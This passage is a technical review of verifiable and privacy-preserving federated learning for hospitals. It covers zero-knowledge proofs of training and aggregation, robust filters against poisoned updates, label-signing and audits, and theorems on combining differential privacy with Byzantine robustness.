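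IV-FED's protocol uses an accumulator, a short value that represents a whole set and allows quick proofs of membership. A hospital could use one to lock in its record of the training before the server chooses what to inspect. To find poisoned data, IV-FED uses adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input designed to alter a model's answer. Such methods generally look for records that respond to these changes differently from clean ones. They may find an image with a hidden trigger, but a false label on an ordinary scan would be harder to find if the scan could plausibly belong to either class.

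### ZKBoost: proving training without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of training supports the same kind of claim as Sentinel without requiring trust in a chip. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method for tables of data such as laboratory results. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

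The owner of the model commits to a dataset $D$ and a model $M$, then proves that

$$M = \text{Train}(D)$$

for the agreed training program, without revealing either. Repeating the training inside a proof would be very slow. ZKBoost instead starts from the finished trees and checks that training on the committed records would have produced them:

1. Every label is 0 or 1.
2. The model's starting score matches the share of records with label 1.
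3. Each record ends up in the right leaf of each tree.
4. Each split in a tree is the best available one for those records.
5. The value in each leaf follows from the records that reached it.

The proof can handle different trees in parallel because it doesn't have to rebuild them in order. Melissaris and colleagues also had to replace the usual decimal arithmetic so that there is only one correct answer to check. Decimal arithmetic can give slightly different results on different computers. The models' accuracy stayed within one percentage point of standard XGBoost's.

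They tested the proof on the breast cancer data that Alruwaili and Moulahi used for FedSecure-Chain, and on larger datasets about credit and forest cover. Each model had 100 trees.

| Dataset | Time, fast local network | Time, slower network | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569 records) | 19 min | 32 min | 52 GB |
| Credit default (about 30,000 records) | 22 min | 38 min | 61 GB |
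| Forest cover (tens of thousands of records) | 53 min | 93 min | 154 GB |

The credit dataset has more than 50 times as many records as the breast cancer dataset, but its proof took only 17% longer on the fast network. Proof time depends much more on the number of trees. These tests used one processor thread, so a hospital could speed up the proof by using more threads.

ZKBoost is not a federated system, but it could suit one like SFPA, where each hospital would have to prove its training only once. Melissaris and colleagues also adapted their method to random forests, the kind of model that SFPA uses. A proof for 64 trees and 16,384 records took 5.5 minutes on the fast network, compared with 17.6 minutes for Sparrow, an earlier system. Neither time includes the random sampling of records for each tree.

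The hospital and the verifier have to exchange messages throughout the proof, so an auditor could not download it a year later and check it, as they could with a RoFL proof. Melissaris and colleagues suggest a version that anyone could verify, but expect it to take longer to produce.

### How flipped labels produce a valid proof

Suppose a hospital has four patients with tumours of 5, 8, 30 and 40 millimetres. The two small tumours are benign (label 0) and the two large ones are malignant (label 1). Half the labels are 1, so XGBoost starts with a probability of 0.5 for each patient, which corresponds to a score of 0. Positive scores mean "malignant".

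For each record, XGBoost calculates the difference between the predicted probability and the label, $p - y$. This is 0.5 for each benign tumour and −0.5 for each malignant one. A leaf that receives several records changes their scores by

$$-\eta\,\frac{G}{H+\lambda},$$

where $G$ is the sum of the differences, $H$ is the sum of $p(1-p)$, and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are settings that keep the change small. The best split puts the small tumours in one leaf and the large ones in another. For the small tumours, $G$ is 1 and $H$ is 0.5. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$, as in ZKBoost's experiments, their score falls by 0.2, while the score of the large tumours rises by 0.2.

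Now suppose a technician swaps all four labels before the hospital commits to its data:

| | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| All labels are 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Starting score | 0 | 0 |
| Best split | Between 8 and 30 mm | Between 8 and 30 mm |
| New score, small tumours | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| New score, large tumours | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Proof of training | Valid | Valid |

The best split stays the same because XGBoost judges splits by the squares of $G$, and swapping the labels only changes the signs of $G$. The leaf values are correct for the labels that the hospital committed to. The model now treats large tumours as benign, but the proof is valid because the hospital trained correctly on those labels. If the technician had swapped only one label, the best split might have moved, but the proof would still have passed because it would have checked the split against the false label.

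Al Zami, Uddin and Nguyen (2025), in *Secure UAV-assisted Federated Learning*, claim the opposite for their zkFed system, in which a drone acts as the aggregator. From the 20th round of their experiments, one participant trained on swapped labels, such as images of the digit 2 labelled as 7. They report that its updates failed the zero-knowledge proof. With zkFed, final accuracy was 92% on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing, compared with about 80% and about 62% without it.

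The published algorithm doesn't account for this result. Participants encrypt and sign their updates but don't prove anything about their training. Only the aggregator produces a proof, which shows that it combined the encrypted updates correctly. If three participants send 1, 1 and −1, the aggregator can correctly prove that the total is 1, even if the −1 comes from swapped labels.

Accuracy also dipped under zkFed when the attack began. Al Zami and colleagues describe the dip as the moment when the system rejected the poisoned update, but an update rejected before being combined with the others could not have affected the model. The aggregator's proof took only 1.5 milliseconds for a model with about 230,000 parameters, far too little time to prove that anyone had trained it. The graphs of attack success are partly illustrative, since Al Zami and colleagues say that a spike in them "simulates"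 the start of the attack. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a zero-knowledge proof can recognise a false label.

### Proving accuracy instead of training

A hospital could prove how well its model performs instead of how it trained the model. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning*, call their method "Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training", but it proves the model's accuracy on a shared test set:

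1. The organiser generates the keys for making and checking proofs. The participants must trust it to do this honestly.
2. Each participant trains a model and commits to it.
3. The organiser sends out the test cases and their correct labels.
4. The participant runs its model on them and proves how many answers are right.
5. The other participants verify the proofs, starting with the highest claimed accuracy. The first participant whose proof passes becomes the leader for that round and combines the models that reach a required accuracy.

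The hospital with the swapped labels would pass a proof of training but fail this test, because its model would misread the tumours in the test set. Like SFPA's reference cases, the test can miss backdoors and errors on rare conditions. The order of the steps stops participants from training on the test cases in the first round, but they could do so in later rounds unless the organiser used new cases each time.

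In tests that Fu and colleagues ran on a laptop, each participant took 168 seconds to prove accuracy on handwritten digits, with a network of about 100,000 parameters, and 195 seconds on small colour photographs. Verification took about five seconds. Generating the keys took more than three minutes, but the organiser needs to do this only once. At 168 seconds per round, 100 rounds would add 4.7 hours to each hospital's work.

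In the experiments, attackers exaggerated their accuracy to become leader and then replaced the shared model with random numbers. The model's accuracy was unaffected when a third of the participants did this. The experiments did not include poisoned training data or medical records.

The scheme hides models from the participants who verify the proofs, but the leader needs to read every model it combines. Participants also post the address of their model on a public file-sharing network. Fu and colleagues do not describe encrypting the files, and anyone with the address could download an unencrypted model. Hospitals would also need test cases they could lawfully share with every member.

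### What zkFL-Health proves about the aggregator

Sharma, Petrovic and Kaushik (2025), in *zkFL-Health*, designed their system mainly to check the aggregator. The aggregator could otherwise leave out a hospital it dislikes, change the weights or insert an update of its own. One round works as follows:

1. Each hospital trains on its own records, hashes its update together with a random number, and signs the result.
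2. It sends the update to the aggregator's enclave through an encrypted channel.
3. The enclave checks the signatures and hashes, then calculates the weighted average.
4. The aggregator produces a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed updates and followed the rule.
5. A smart contract verifies the proof and records it on a ledger with a hash of the new model. The hospitals download the model and check it against this hash.

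The random number in step 1 is the salt that TBFL and FedSecure-Chain lack.

Sharma and colleagues correctly write that zero-knowledge proofs show "computation correctness, not data truthfulness". But they later say the system mitigates poisoning because each update must be "provably derived from valid local training". None of the five steps provides such a proof. The hospital's hash and signature show only which update it sent, so the system would accept an invented update as easily as one trained on swapped labels.

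The zkFL-Health paper also lists range proofs as a defence, to keep the lengths of updates within "medically valid bounds". But the protocol has no step in which hospitals make these proofs, and the length of an update has no medical meaning. Elsewhere the paper says that zkFL-Health moves training to trusted hardware. That could support a claim about training, but the protocol runs only the aggregation there.

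What the proof covers is also narrower than it first appears. Sharma and colleagues say that they use trusted hardware strictly to keep updates confidential and rely on proofs for correctness. But in a note on the proving times, they explain that the proof covers the metadata and the logic of the aggregation, and that the enclave handles the full calculation over 8 million parameters. The system therefore supports each claim in a different way:

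| Claim | Evidence in zkFL-Health |
|---|---|
| This hospital sent this update | Signature and hash |
| The aggregator followed the agreed steps with the committed updates | Zero-knowledge proof |
| The average is right for every parameter | Trusted hardware |
| The aggregator's operator could not read the updates | Trusted hardware |
| The hospital trained as agreed | None |
| The records are true | None |

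If someone broke into the enclave, the hospitals could lose both their privacy and their assurance that the average was right. Sharma and colleagues call the system "trustless", but they state that hospitals must trust the hardware manufacturer.

The test simulated five hospitals. One model screened 224,316 chest X-rays for disease, and another predicted deaths in hospital from the intensive care records of 38,000 patients.

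| Method | AUC, chest X-rays | AUC, hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.887 | 0.860 |
| Federated averaging | 0.865 | 0.855 |
| zkFL-Health | 0.864 | 0.852 |
| Federated averaging with differential privacy | 0.760 | 0.810 |

As expected, zkFL-Health matches federated averaging, since it calculates the same average. The comparison with differential privacy is less useful because zkFL-Health doesn't limit what the finished model can reveal about a patient unless the federation also adds noise.

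For the X-ray model, producing a proof took 45 seconds on a powerful graphics processor and about ten minutes on an ordinary one. Over 100 rounds, that comes to about 75 minutes on the powerful processor and 17 hours on the ordinary one. Verifying a proof took less than 10 milliseconds. The ledger cost an estimated $8.50 per round on Ethereum and almost nothing if it was private.

These figures need independent confirmation. Sharma and colleagues assumed that trusted hardware was available, so the times may leave out the time added by running inside an enclave. The reported proof size of 128 bytes is typical of Groth16, which they say they decided against, and smaller than is normal for Halo2, which they say they used. They did not run a poisoning attack, so there is no evidence of how well zkFL-Health resists one.

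### Proving that outliers were excluded

In September 2026, Lesaignoux and colleagues published a protocol whose proof covers every parameter and doesn't depend on special hardware. The proof also covers a filter for suspicious updates, which zkFL-Health leaves to other parts of the federation. The drawback is that the aggregator reads every update.

Each hospital scales its update to a length of 1 and publishes commitments to the scaled parameters and the original length. It sends the aggregator the actual values. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates, measures the cosine similarity between each update and the total, and excludes those below a public threshold. Suppose four hospitals send these updates, which add up to (1.4, 1.4):

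| Hospital | Scaled update | Similarity to the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.99 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.99 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −0.71 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the aggregator excludes only D. Because the updates are scaled first, D can't pull the total towards its own update by sending a longer one, as an attacker could in FedSecure-Chain.

Calculating a cosine requires division and a square root, which are expensive to prove. The aggregator therefore proves an equivalent statement. If $w_i$ is the scaled update, $\bar w$ is the total and $T$ is the threshold, the update passes when

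$$\langle \bar w, w_i\rangle^2 \ge T^2\, \lVert \bar w\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar w, w_i\rangle \ge 0.$$

For A, the left side is $1.4^2 = 1.96$ and the right side is $0.25 \times 3.92 = 0.98$, so it passes. D has the same square, because $(-1.4)^2$ is also 1.96, so only the requirement that the product isn't negative excludes it.

For each hospital, the aggregator commits to a hidden 1 if the update passed and a hidden 0 if it failed. It proves that these values are right, multiplies each update by its value, and proves that the published model is the average of the updates that remain. Anyone checking the proof also confirms that it includes every signed submission that arrived before the deadline, so the aggregator can't pretend that a hospital never sent an update.

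The proof shows that the aggregator applied the rule correctly, but the rule may be a poor one. With a threshold of 0.9, close to the 0.903 in the timing tests, the aggregator would exclude A as well. If A were a children's hospital, the proof would be valid even though the aggregator had excluded an honest participant. A hospital that had swapped labels would stay in if its update had a similarity of 0.95. The core protocol also restores each accepted update to its original length without limiting that length. An attacker could therefore send an update that points in an acceptable direction but is a hundred times too long, unless the federation added a range proof.

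Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately hide which updates failed, and even how many, to make it harder for attackers to learn how close they can get to the threshold. As a result, A could take part in every round without finding out that the model had never learned from its patients. Publishing the exclusions would reduce the computation needed for the proofs, but it would also show everyone which hospitals' updates had failed.

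Group signatures can also keep the public record from revealing which hospitals took part, because they show that a member signed without showing which one. A suitable version still exposes a member that submits two updates in the same round.

The researchers tested the filter on handwritten characters, tweets and synthetic tabular data, with 20 or 30 participants and six kinds of attack. On the handwritten characters, it classified every participant correctly under five of the attacks, including label flipping. Under the sixth, its classification accuracy fell from about 91% when a tenth of the participants were malicious to 81% when 40% were. Across all three datasets, attacks reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points with the filter, 2.8 with the median and 4.1 with Krum. The reduction was 1.8 points with FLAegis, an earlier filter from some of the same researchers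 that would be impractical to prove, so making the filter provable sacrificed about one point of accuracy.

The results for label flipping may not carry over to hospitals, because Lesaignoux and colleagues did not use medical data. Their proofs take minutes to generate and verify and need hundreds of megabytes of storage. Time and storage both grow in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of hospitals, so large imaging models would need much more of each. Lesaignoux and colleagues argue that even hours could be acceptable for medical imaging, because collecting and preparing scans takes far longer.

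A federation could run this aggregator inside an enclave, as in zkFL-Health. A successful attack on the hardware would expose the updates but would not let the aggregator falsify the result, because the proof does not depend on the hardware. Generating the proofs would probably take longer inside the enclave. Lesaignoux and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### Tying the proof to true records

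Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, suggest addressing the use of fake or low-quality data by having each participant commit to its dataset and prove that it trained on it. The example with the four tumours shows why this is not enough, since the technician swapped the labels before the hospital committed to them. But if outside evidence can establish that the committed records are true, a proof of training shows that the update was computed from true records.

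One way to do this is for the laboratory to sign each biopsy result before sending it to the hospital. The hospital would commit to the signed results and prove, without revealing them, that each has a valid signature and that none appears twice. A technician who changed "malignant" to "benign" would invalidate the signature.

The hospital could still choose which results to use. Suppose the laboratory signs 1,000 results, of which 100 are malignant, and the hospital leaves out 90 of the malignant ones. The remaining 910 signatures are all valid, but the model is trained on only 10 malignant results. To prevent this, the laboratory could also sign a hash of the complete list, and the hospital would prove that it used every result on the list. The proof would have to allow for legitimate exclusions, such as patients who refused consent. It would also have to cover any changes the hospital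 made to the records before training, such as removing names or resizing images.

Signatures are less useful for diagnoses that doctors reach by judgement. A radiologist can sign a report, but the signature shows only who made the diagnosis. If the radiologist is the insider or makes a mistake, the label will be false even though the signature is valid.

Melissaris and colleagues mention that the committed dataset could belong to someone other than the model's owner, and that further proofs could show that the data came from an approved source. Their experiments test neither possibility. Rizzini and colleagues conclude from their survey that verifying data appears feasible but few systems do it.

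**Audits of committed datasets** need less new technology. The hospital puts its records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root before training. An auditor then picks rows at random, and the hospital reveals them with the hashes that connect them to the root. The auditor compares these rows with the patients' charts or with the laboratory's own copies. If a share $f$ of the rows is false, the chance that a sample of $n$ rows misses all of them is about

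$$(1-f)^n.$$

An auditor would have to check about 120 charts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned records among 10,000 in the simulation that Abtahi cites. With only 50 poisoned records, the auditor would have to check about 600. These figures assume that the auditor recognises a false record on sight. That is realistic for a label that contradicts the chart, but not for an image with slightly altered pixels, unless the auditor has the original from the scanner.

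Without a proof of training, a hospital could show the auditor a clean dataset and train on another. With a proof like ZKBoost's, the hospital would prove that its model came from the dataset with the published root, so the auditor would know that the sampled rows belonged to the training data. The auditor would see only the sampled patients' records, and the other hospitals would see none. None of the experiments with Sentinel, ZKBoost or zkFL-Health included an audit of this kind.

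**Data valuation** estimates how much each hospital's data improve the shared model. The simplest method is to train the model with and without a hospital's data. If the model is right on 80% of test cases without the data and 74% with them, the hospital's value is −6 points, which might be a sign of poisoning.

This method undervalues hospitals with similar patients. If two hospitals have nearly the same data, removing either one changes little, so both get a value near zero even if removing both would make the model worse. The Shapley value corrects for this by averaging a hospital's effect over every order in which the hospitals could join. With ten hospitals there are 1,024 groups to evaluate, so researchers usually estimate the value from a sample.

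A valuation also depends on the test cases, so it can misjudge a children's hospital or miss a backdoor, as SFPA's test can. It may also miss false labels, since Karami and colleagues' detector did badly against them even though one of its signals was each update's estimated contribution to accuracy. Wang and colleagues propose a proof that lets a participant show how similar its model is to a benchmark that the server trained on clean data. This would stop participants from lying about their similarity scores, but those scores can also misjudge hospitals with unusual patients.

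A low value is therefore a weak reason to exclude a hospital, but a better reason to audit it first. An auditor can compare the hospital's records with the charts and tell whether its labels are false or its patients are just different.

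## Adding noise for privacy while resisting poisoned data: the theorems

A proof of training hides a hospital's records from whoever checks it, but the finished model can still reveal something about them. Differential privacy limits this leak by adding random noise. The noise makes screening harder, because most screens look for updates that differ from the rest, and noise makes every update do so. Two theorems describe how much accuracy is lost by protecting against both leaks and poisoning. If each hospital adds its own noise, some loss is unavoidable in the worst case, and it is largest when the model is big and the hospitals have few patients. Adding the noise once, to the combined result, avoids much of the loss but requires someone to combine the updates before noise is added.

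### What differential privacy promises

Suppose two training sets differ in one record, and the training method includes some randomness. For any group of possible results, let $p$ be the chance that training on the first set gives one of them, and $p'$ the chance with the second set. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets and every group of results,

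$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} p' + \delta.$$

The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in a million. If a result has a 10% chance without a patient's record, including the record raises that chance to at most about 11% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 27% for $\varepsilon = 1$. For $\varepsilon = 10$, the formula allows the chance to be multiplied by up to about 22,000, so it rules out very little. Health care has no agreed limit on $\varepsilon$, and according to *FedMamba-IoMT*, recent work uses values from 0.1 to 10.

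To meet the definition, a hospital usually limits each record's gradient to a maximum length $C$, averages the gradients over a batch of $b$ records, and adds noise from a normal distribution. Replacing one record moves the average by at most $2C/b$, so larger batches need less noise. Some researchers protect a hospital's whole dataset instead of single records. This requires far more noise, because replacing the whole dataset can move the average by as much as $2C$.

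Suppose ten hospitals each need noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every parameter. If each adds its own, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $0.01/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.003. If a trusted aggregator adds the noise once, it needs only 0.001, since one record moves the ten-hospital average a tenth as far as it moves its own hospital's update. The aggregator can also screen the updates before it adds noise.

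*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work which found that, with a trusted aggregator, privacy and resistance to poisoned data can help each other. Limiting the influence of any one record also limits the harm one false record can do. With $k$ false records, the chance of any result can grow by a factor of at most roughly $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that factor is about 2.7 for 100 false records, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is $e^{100}$, which is too large to give any useful protection.

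### How noise hides a poisoned update

Now suppose that each hospital adds its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a model with 10,000 parameters. The noise has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, and this length hardly varies between hospitals. An attacker wants to shift its update by 0.5 in a harmful direction. It can add slightly less noise than it should, with a length of 0.87. The shift and the noise are nearly at right angles, so together they have a length of

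$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.87^2} \approx 1.$$

The poisoned update is then as far from the true honest average as any honest update, so a test of distance alone misses it. If the attacker had added the full noise, the distance would have been about 1.12. That would stand out if the honest hospitals' updates differed only in their noise, but real hospitals' updates differ in other ways too.

A test along a known direction is much more sensitive. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a shift of 0.5 in that direction is 50 standard deviations. A reference update from clean data could supply one direction to test. That test would expose an attacker who pushed the model the opposite way, but not a backdoor that moved it in a direction nobody tested. In a randomly chosen direction, the shift typically measures about 0.005, which is less than the noise.

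The aggregator could instead search for the direction in which the updates vary most. This works poorly in small federations. With ten hospitals, noise alone produces a standard deviation of about

$$0.01 \times \left(1 + \sqrt{10{,}000/10}\right) \approx 0.33$$

in some direction, while one attacker's shift of 0.5 adds a standard deviation of only 0.15. With 10,000 participants, the noise would produce about 0.02, and the same shift by a tenth of them would be obvious.

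### The 2021 result: batches must grow with the model

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, studied what happens when participants add noise and the aggregator then applies a standard robust rule. They assume that:

- honest participants all draw their data from the same distribution;
- each sends one gradient per step, of length at most $G$, computed from a batch of $b$ records;
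- the aggregator follows the protocol but may study what it receives;
- $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and covers a single step, not the whole of training.

The noise on each parameter then has a standard deviation of

$$s = \frac{2G\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon},$$

and over $d$ parameters its length is about $s\sqrt{d}$. The known proofs that a robust rule works require the spread of honest updates to be small compared with the true gradient $g$:

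$$\frac{\sqrt{V + d s^2}}{\lVert g \rVert} \le k.$$

Here $V$ is the variance that honest updates would have without noise, and $k$ depends on the rule and on the number of attackers $f$ among the $n$ participants. For a rule that averages the $n-f$ updates closest together, $k = (n-f)/(\sqrt{8}f)$. With one attacker among ten hospitals, $k$ is about 3.2.

Since the true gradient is no longer than $G$ and $V$ can't be negative, the condition must fail unless

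$$b \ge \frac{8f}{n-f} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{d \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The batch must therefore grow with the square root of the number of parameters, or the share of attackers must shrink. Guerraoui and colleagues derive similar requirements for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

For the 4,225-parameter model that Tertulino and colleagues trained on MIMIC-IV, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and batches of 100 records, the noise would be almost 13 times as long as the longest permitted gradient. With one attacker among ten hospitals, the batches would need at least 396 records. For an imaging network with 11 million parameters, they would need more than 20,000. Both batches would have to be larger later in training, when the true gradient is much shorter than $G$.

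The condition behind these batch sizes is sufficient for a rule to work, but nobody has shown it to be necessary. With smaller batches, a rule might still resist an attack, but there would be no proof that it does.

A second theorem in the paper supposes that some rule does keep its guarantee in spite of the noise. It also assumes that the training error is strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that its slope changes smoothly. After $T$ steps, the expected error above that lowest point is then of the order of

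$$\frac{d \ln(1/\delta)}{T b^2 \varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof of the upper bound uses the guarantee that each step moves in the right direction on average, while the noise adds about $d s^2$ to the step's squared length. With step sizes that shrink over time, the error falls in proportion to $1/T$, but the factor $d$ remains. For the lower bound, Guerraoui and colleagues assume a perfect rule that always picks one honest participant's update. Training then amounts to estimating an average from $T$ noisy measurements, and a classical statistical bound limits how accurate any such estimate can be. Without privacy noise, the factor $d$ disappears.

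The $\varepsilon$ in the formula covers only one step, so the apparent benefit of long training comes with weaker overall privacy. By simple addition, 100 steps at 0.5 each have a total $\varepsilon$ of 50. Tighter accounting gives a lower total, though it still grows with every step.

Guerraoui and colleagues also trained a 69-parameter model to recognise phishing, with 11 participants, five of them malicious. Batches of ten records were enough when there was neither noise nor an attack. With batches of 50, the model still worked well under noise or an attack alone, but noticeably worse when the two were combined. With batches of 500, it worked well even under both.

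### The 2023 result: three costs

Allouah and colleagues asked more generally how accurate the model can be under any aggregation rule. They assume $n$ hospitals with $m$ records each, and $f$ of the hospitals, fewer than half, may send anything. The aggregator is again curious but follows the protocol. Here $\varepsilon$ covers everything a hospital sends over the whole of training. The hospitals' data may differ, and $G^2$ now bounds the average squared distance between an honest hospital's gradient and the honest average.

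Apart from logarithmic factors, they prove that the worst-case error is at least of the order of

$$\frac{d}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f G^2}{n}.$$

The first term comes from privacy alone. The proof assumes that all $n$ hospitals have the same dataset. The federation is then equivalent to one algorithm that uses a single dataset $n$ times, which weakens its privacy from $\varepsilon$ to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Putting that value into a known limit for a single private dataset gives the term.

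The last term is the error that resisting attackers would cause even if no noise were added. An unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest children's hospital, so the algorithm must give an answer that is not too wrong in either case.

The middle term is the extra error from requiring both privacy and resistance to poisoned data. Allouah and colleagues consider a single parameter and one hospital with real data. They fill $f$ other datasets with −1 and the rest with +1. Any $f$ hospitals could be the poisoned ones, so the algorithm's answer must be close to the average of every group of $n-f$ hospitals. They show that such an answer also gives an estimate of the real hospital's average. Privacy limits how accurate that estimate can be, and therefore how accurate the answer can be.

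They also present an algorithm that nearly matches the bound if the error is smooth and strongly convex and every record's gradient has a limited length. Each hospital sends a running average of its noisy gradients. Using a rule called SMEA, the aggregator checks every group of $n-f$ hospitals, finds the one whose submissions have the smallest maximum variation in any direction, and averages those submissions. The number of groups grows very quickly with the size of the federation, but ten hospitals form only 10 groups if there is one attacker and 120 if there are three.

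### Hospital numbers in the bound

The table shows the bound that the algorithm achieves with ten hospitals, one of them malicious, when $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The maximum permitted gradient length is 1, and $G$ is 0.1. The small model has 4,225 parameters and the large one 11 million.

| Source of error | Small model, 10,000 records each | Small model, 100 records each | Large model, 10,000 records each |
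|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | 0.00006 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Both protections, with SMEA | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Both protections, with the median | 0.00006 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Differences between hospitals | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

These figures are useful for comparison but not for predicting loss of accuracy, because they leave out constants and neural networks are not strongly convex. A hundredfold drop in records makes the privacy terms 10,000 times larger, which is a problem for rare diseases, where records are few. With plenty of records and a small model, the differences between hospitals matter most, so adding less noise would hardly help.

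With SMEA, combining the two protections adds very little error, only $f/d$ times the error from privacy alone. With the median, the proved bound on this added error is $d$ times larger, so one attacker doubles the bound on the privacy error and three attackers quadruple it. This part of the conflict comes from the choice of rule, and better engineering can remove it.

No rule can remove the error term for differences between hospitals, with or without noise. The extra error from combining the protections is also proved to be unavoidable for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, as long as hospitals have to protect their messages from the aggregator. The proof for privacy alone needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$, below about 0.018 for ten hospitals with 10,000 records each. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the table therefore shows an error that an algorithm can achieve with privacy alone, but this hasn't been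 proved to be the lowest possible. All three results are for the worst case, and a real federation may have easier data.

The theorem also assumes that attackers can send anything, including updates with too little noise. Allouah and colleagues cite a 2022 result that the two protections no longer conflict in this way if attackers can only corrupt data before honest software adds the noise. A technician who flips labels is this kind of attacker. The result covers a simpler task than training a model, so it is only suggestive, but it gives hospitals a reason to want proof that each participant clipped its gradients and added its noise as agreed.

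### Errors on new patients

Both theorems concern error on the training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, studied the gap between that error and the error on new data. They proved that when there are attackers, adding more noise widens the gap when the noise is low but narrows it beyond a threshold.

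The researchers' explanation is that an attacker who detects a particular record by membership inference can choose updates that make the model depend too heavily on it. Heavy noise prevents this detection. They saw the same rise and fall in simulations with seven participants, mostly with one attacker.

A narrow gap between the model's performance on old and new patients is of little use if the noise has made it bad on both. Boudou and colleagues add that practical values of $\varepsilon$ usually fall in the range where more noise still widens the gap.

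### Changing who has to be trusted

The 2023 limit applies when each hospital protects itself with noise that nobody else helps to hide. Several newer systems change that assumption.

Pairs of hospitals can share secrets. In CafCor, the system in Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, each pair uses a shared random seed to generate noise that cancels in the total, like the masks in secure aggregation, and each hospital also adds a little noise of its own. The noise is small enough for the aggregator to filter the updates by repeatedly finding the direction of greatest variation and reducing the weight of those furthest along it. The main privacy term, leaving out the common factor $d/\varepsilon^2$, compares as follows:

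| Who adds the noise | Error | Ten hospitals, one malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | $1/n$ | 0.10 |
| Pairs with shared seeds | $(f+1)/n^2$ | 0.02 |
| A trusted aggregator | $1/n^2$ | 0.01 |

With five attackers among 100 participants, CafCor read 83% of handwritten digits correctly, matching a system with a trusted aggregator and no attackers. With purely individual noise and no attackers, accuracy reached only about 30%. But the privacy guarantee was very weak, with $\varepsilon$ at about 28, even though it covered each participant's whole dataset. In a separate test of the filter, with a trusted server adding the noise, accuracy stayed at about 90% when attackers flipped labels. The median and trimmed mean reached little more than 50% at best.

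Another approach is to add the noise after combining the updates. *DP-BREM* (2023) first does this with a trusted server. A second version uses secure multiparty computation to protect privacy even from a malicious server, and checks that the noise was generated properly. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026), Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues object that DP-BREM's error bound depends on an unrealistic assumption about how similar the participants' updates are. Their own method drops the assumption that gradients have a limited length, and their proof covers non-convex loss functions like those of neural networks. Hospitals still add their own noise, so the weaker assumptions don't resolve the question of trust.

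*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses small committees of participants instead of a central server. The committees find the median by secure counting, without seeing the individual values. They count how many values are at or below a trial value, such as 0, and add noise to the count. If the result is more than half the total, they search lower; otherwise, they search higher. Each step halves the range. The method requires fewer than a quarter of the participants to be malicious.

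Giskard is better suited to a million phones than to ten hospitals. Finding one parameter in 16 steps, with $\varepsilon$ at about 8, requires adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 to every count of participants at or below a given value. That noise is negligible among 10,000 participants, but with ten hospitals the search depends on whether the count is at least six, and noise of that size can change the answer.

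In the shuffle model, an intermediary mixes up the participants' noisy updates so that nobody knows who sent which, and each participant therefore needs to add less noise. But screening becomes even harder, because the aggregator can't follow a participant from one round to the next. In *RAIN*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested existing defences with shuffling and a fifth of participants malicious. Two that reached about 90% accuracy without shuffling fell below 45% with it.

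RAIN replaces the trusted intermediary with two servers that must not collude. Participants send only the sign of each noisy parameter, and the servers give less weight to updates whose signs disagree with a reference direction. This is a version of the test along a known direction, and it kept accuracy on handwritten digits at around 80% even when 90% of participants were malicious. But the reference direction comes from about 100 public, audited examples, so RAIN has the same weakness as other systems that need reference cases. It would also hide each hospital among only nine others.

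### Experiments with both protections

No published experiment seems to combine privacy noise, robust aggregation and poisoned participants on patients' records, though medical studies have tested parts of the combination. In *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI*, noise reduced accuracy from 95.9% to 92.9%, but that comparison varied only the privacy protections. Raggio and colleagues poisoned real hospital data but left out differential privacy, partly because noise could make the synthetic CT values less accurate and so affect radiation doses. *FedMamba-IoMT* combines differential privacy with resistance to malicious participants, but its data are network traffic from medical devices.

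The closest experiment, in Nayak's *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2024), used 12,000 synthetic records meant to resemble fraud detection or clinical risk scoring, with about 30% in the rarer class. Five of the 20 participants reversed and doubled their updates. The F1 scores measure how well the model finds the rarer class.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
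|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Averaging | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Averaging with noise | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.767 | 0.393 |
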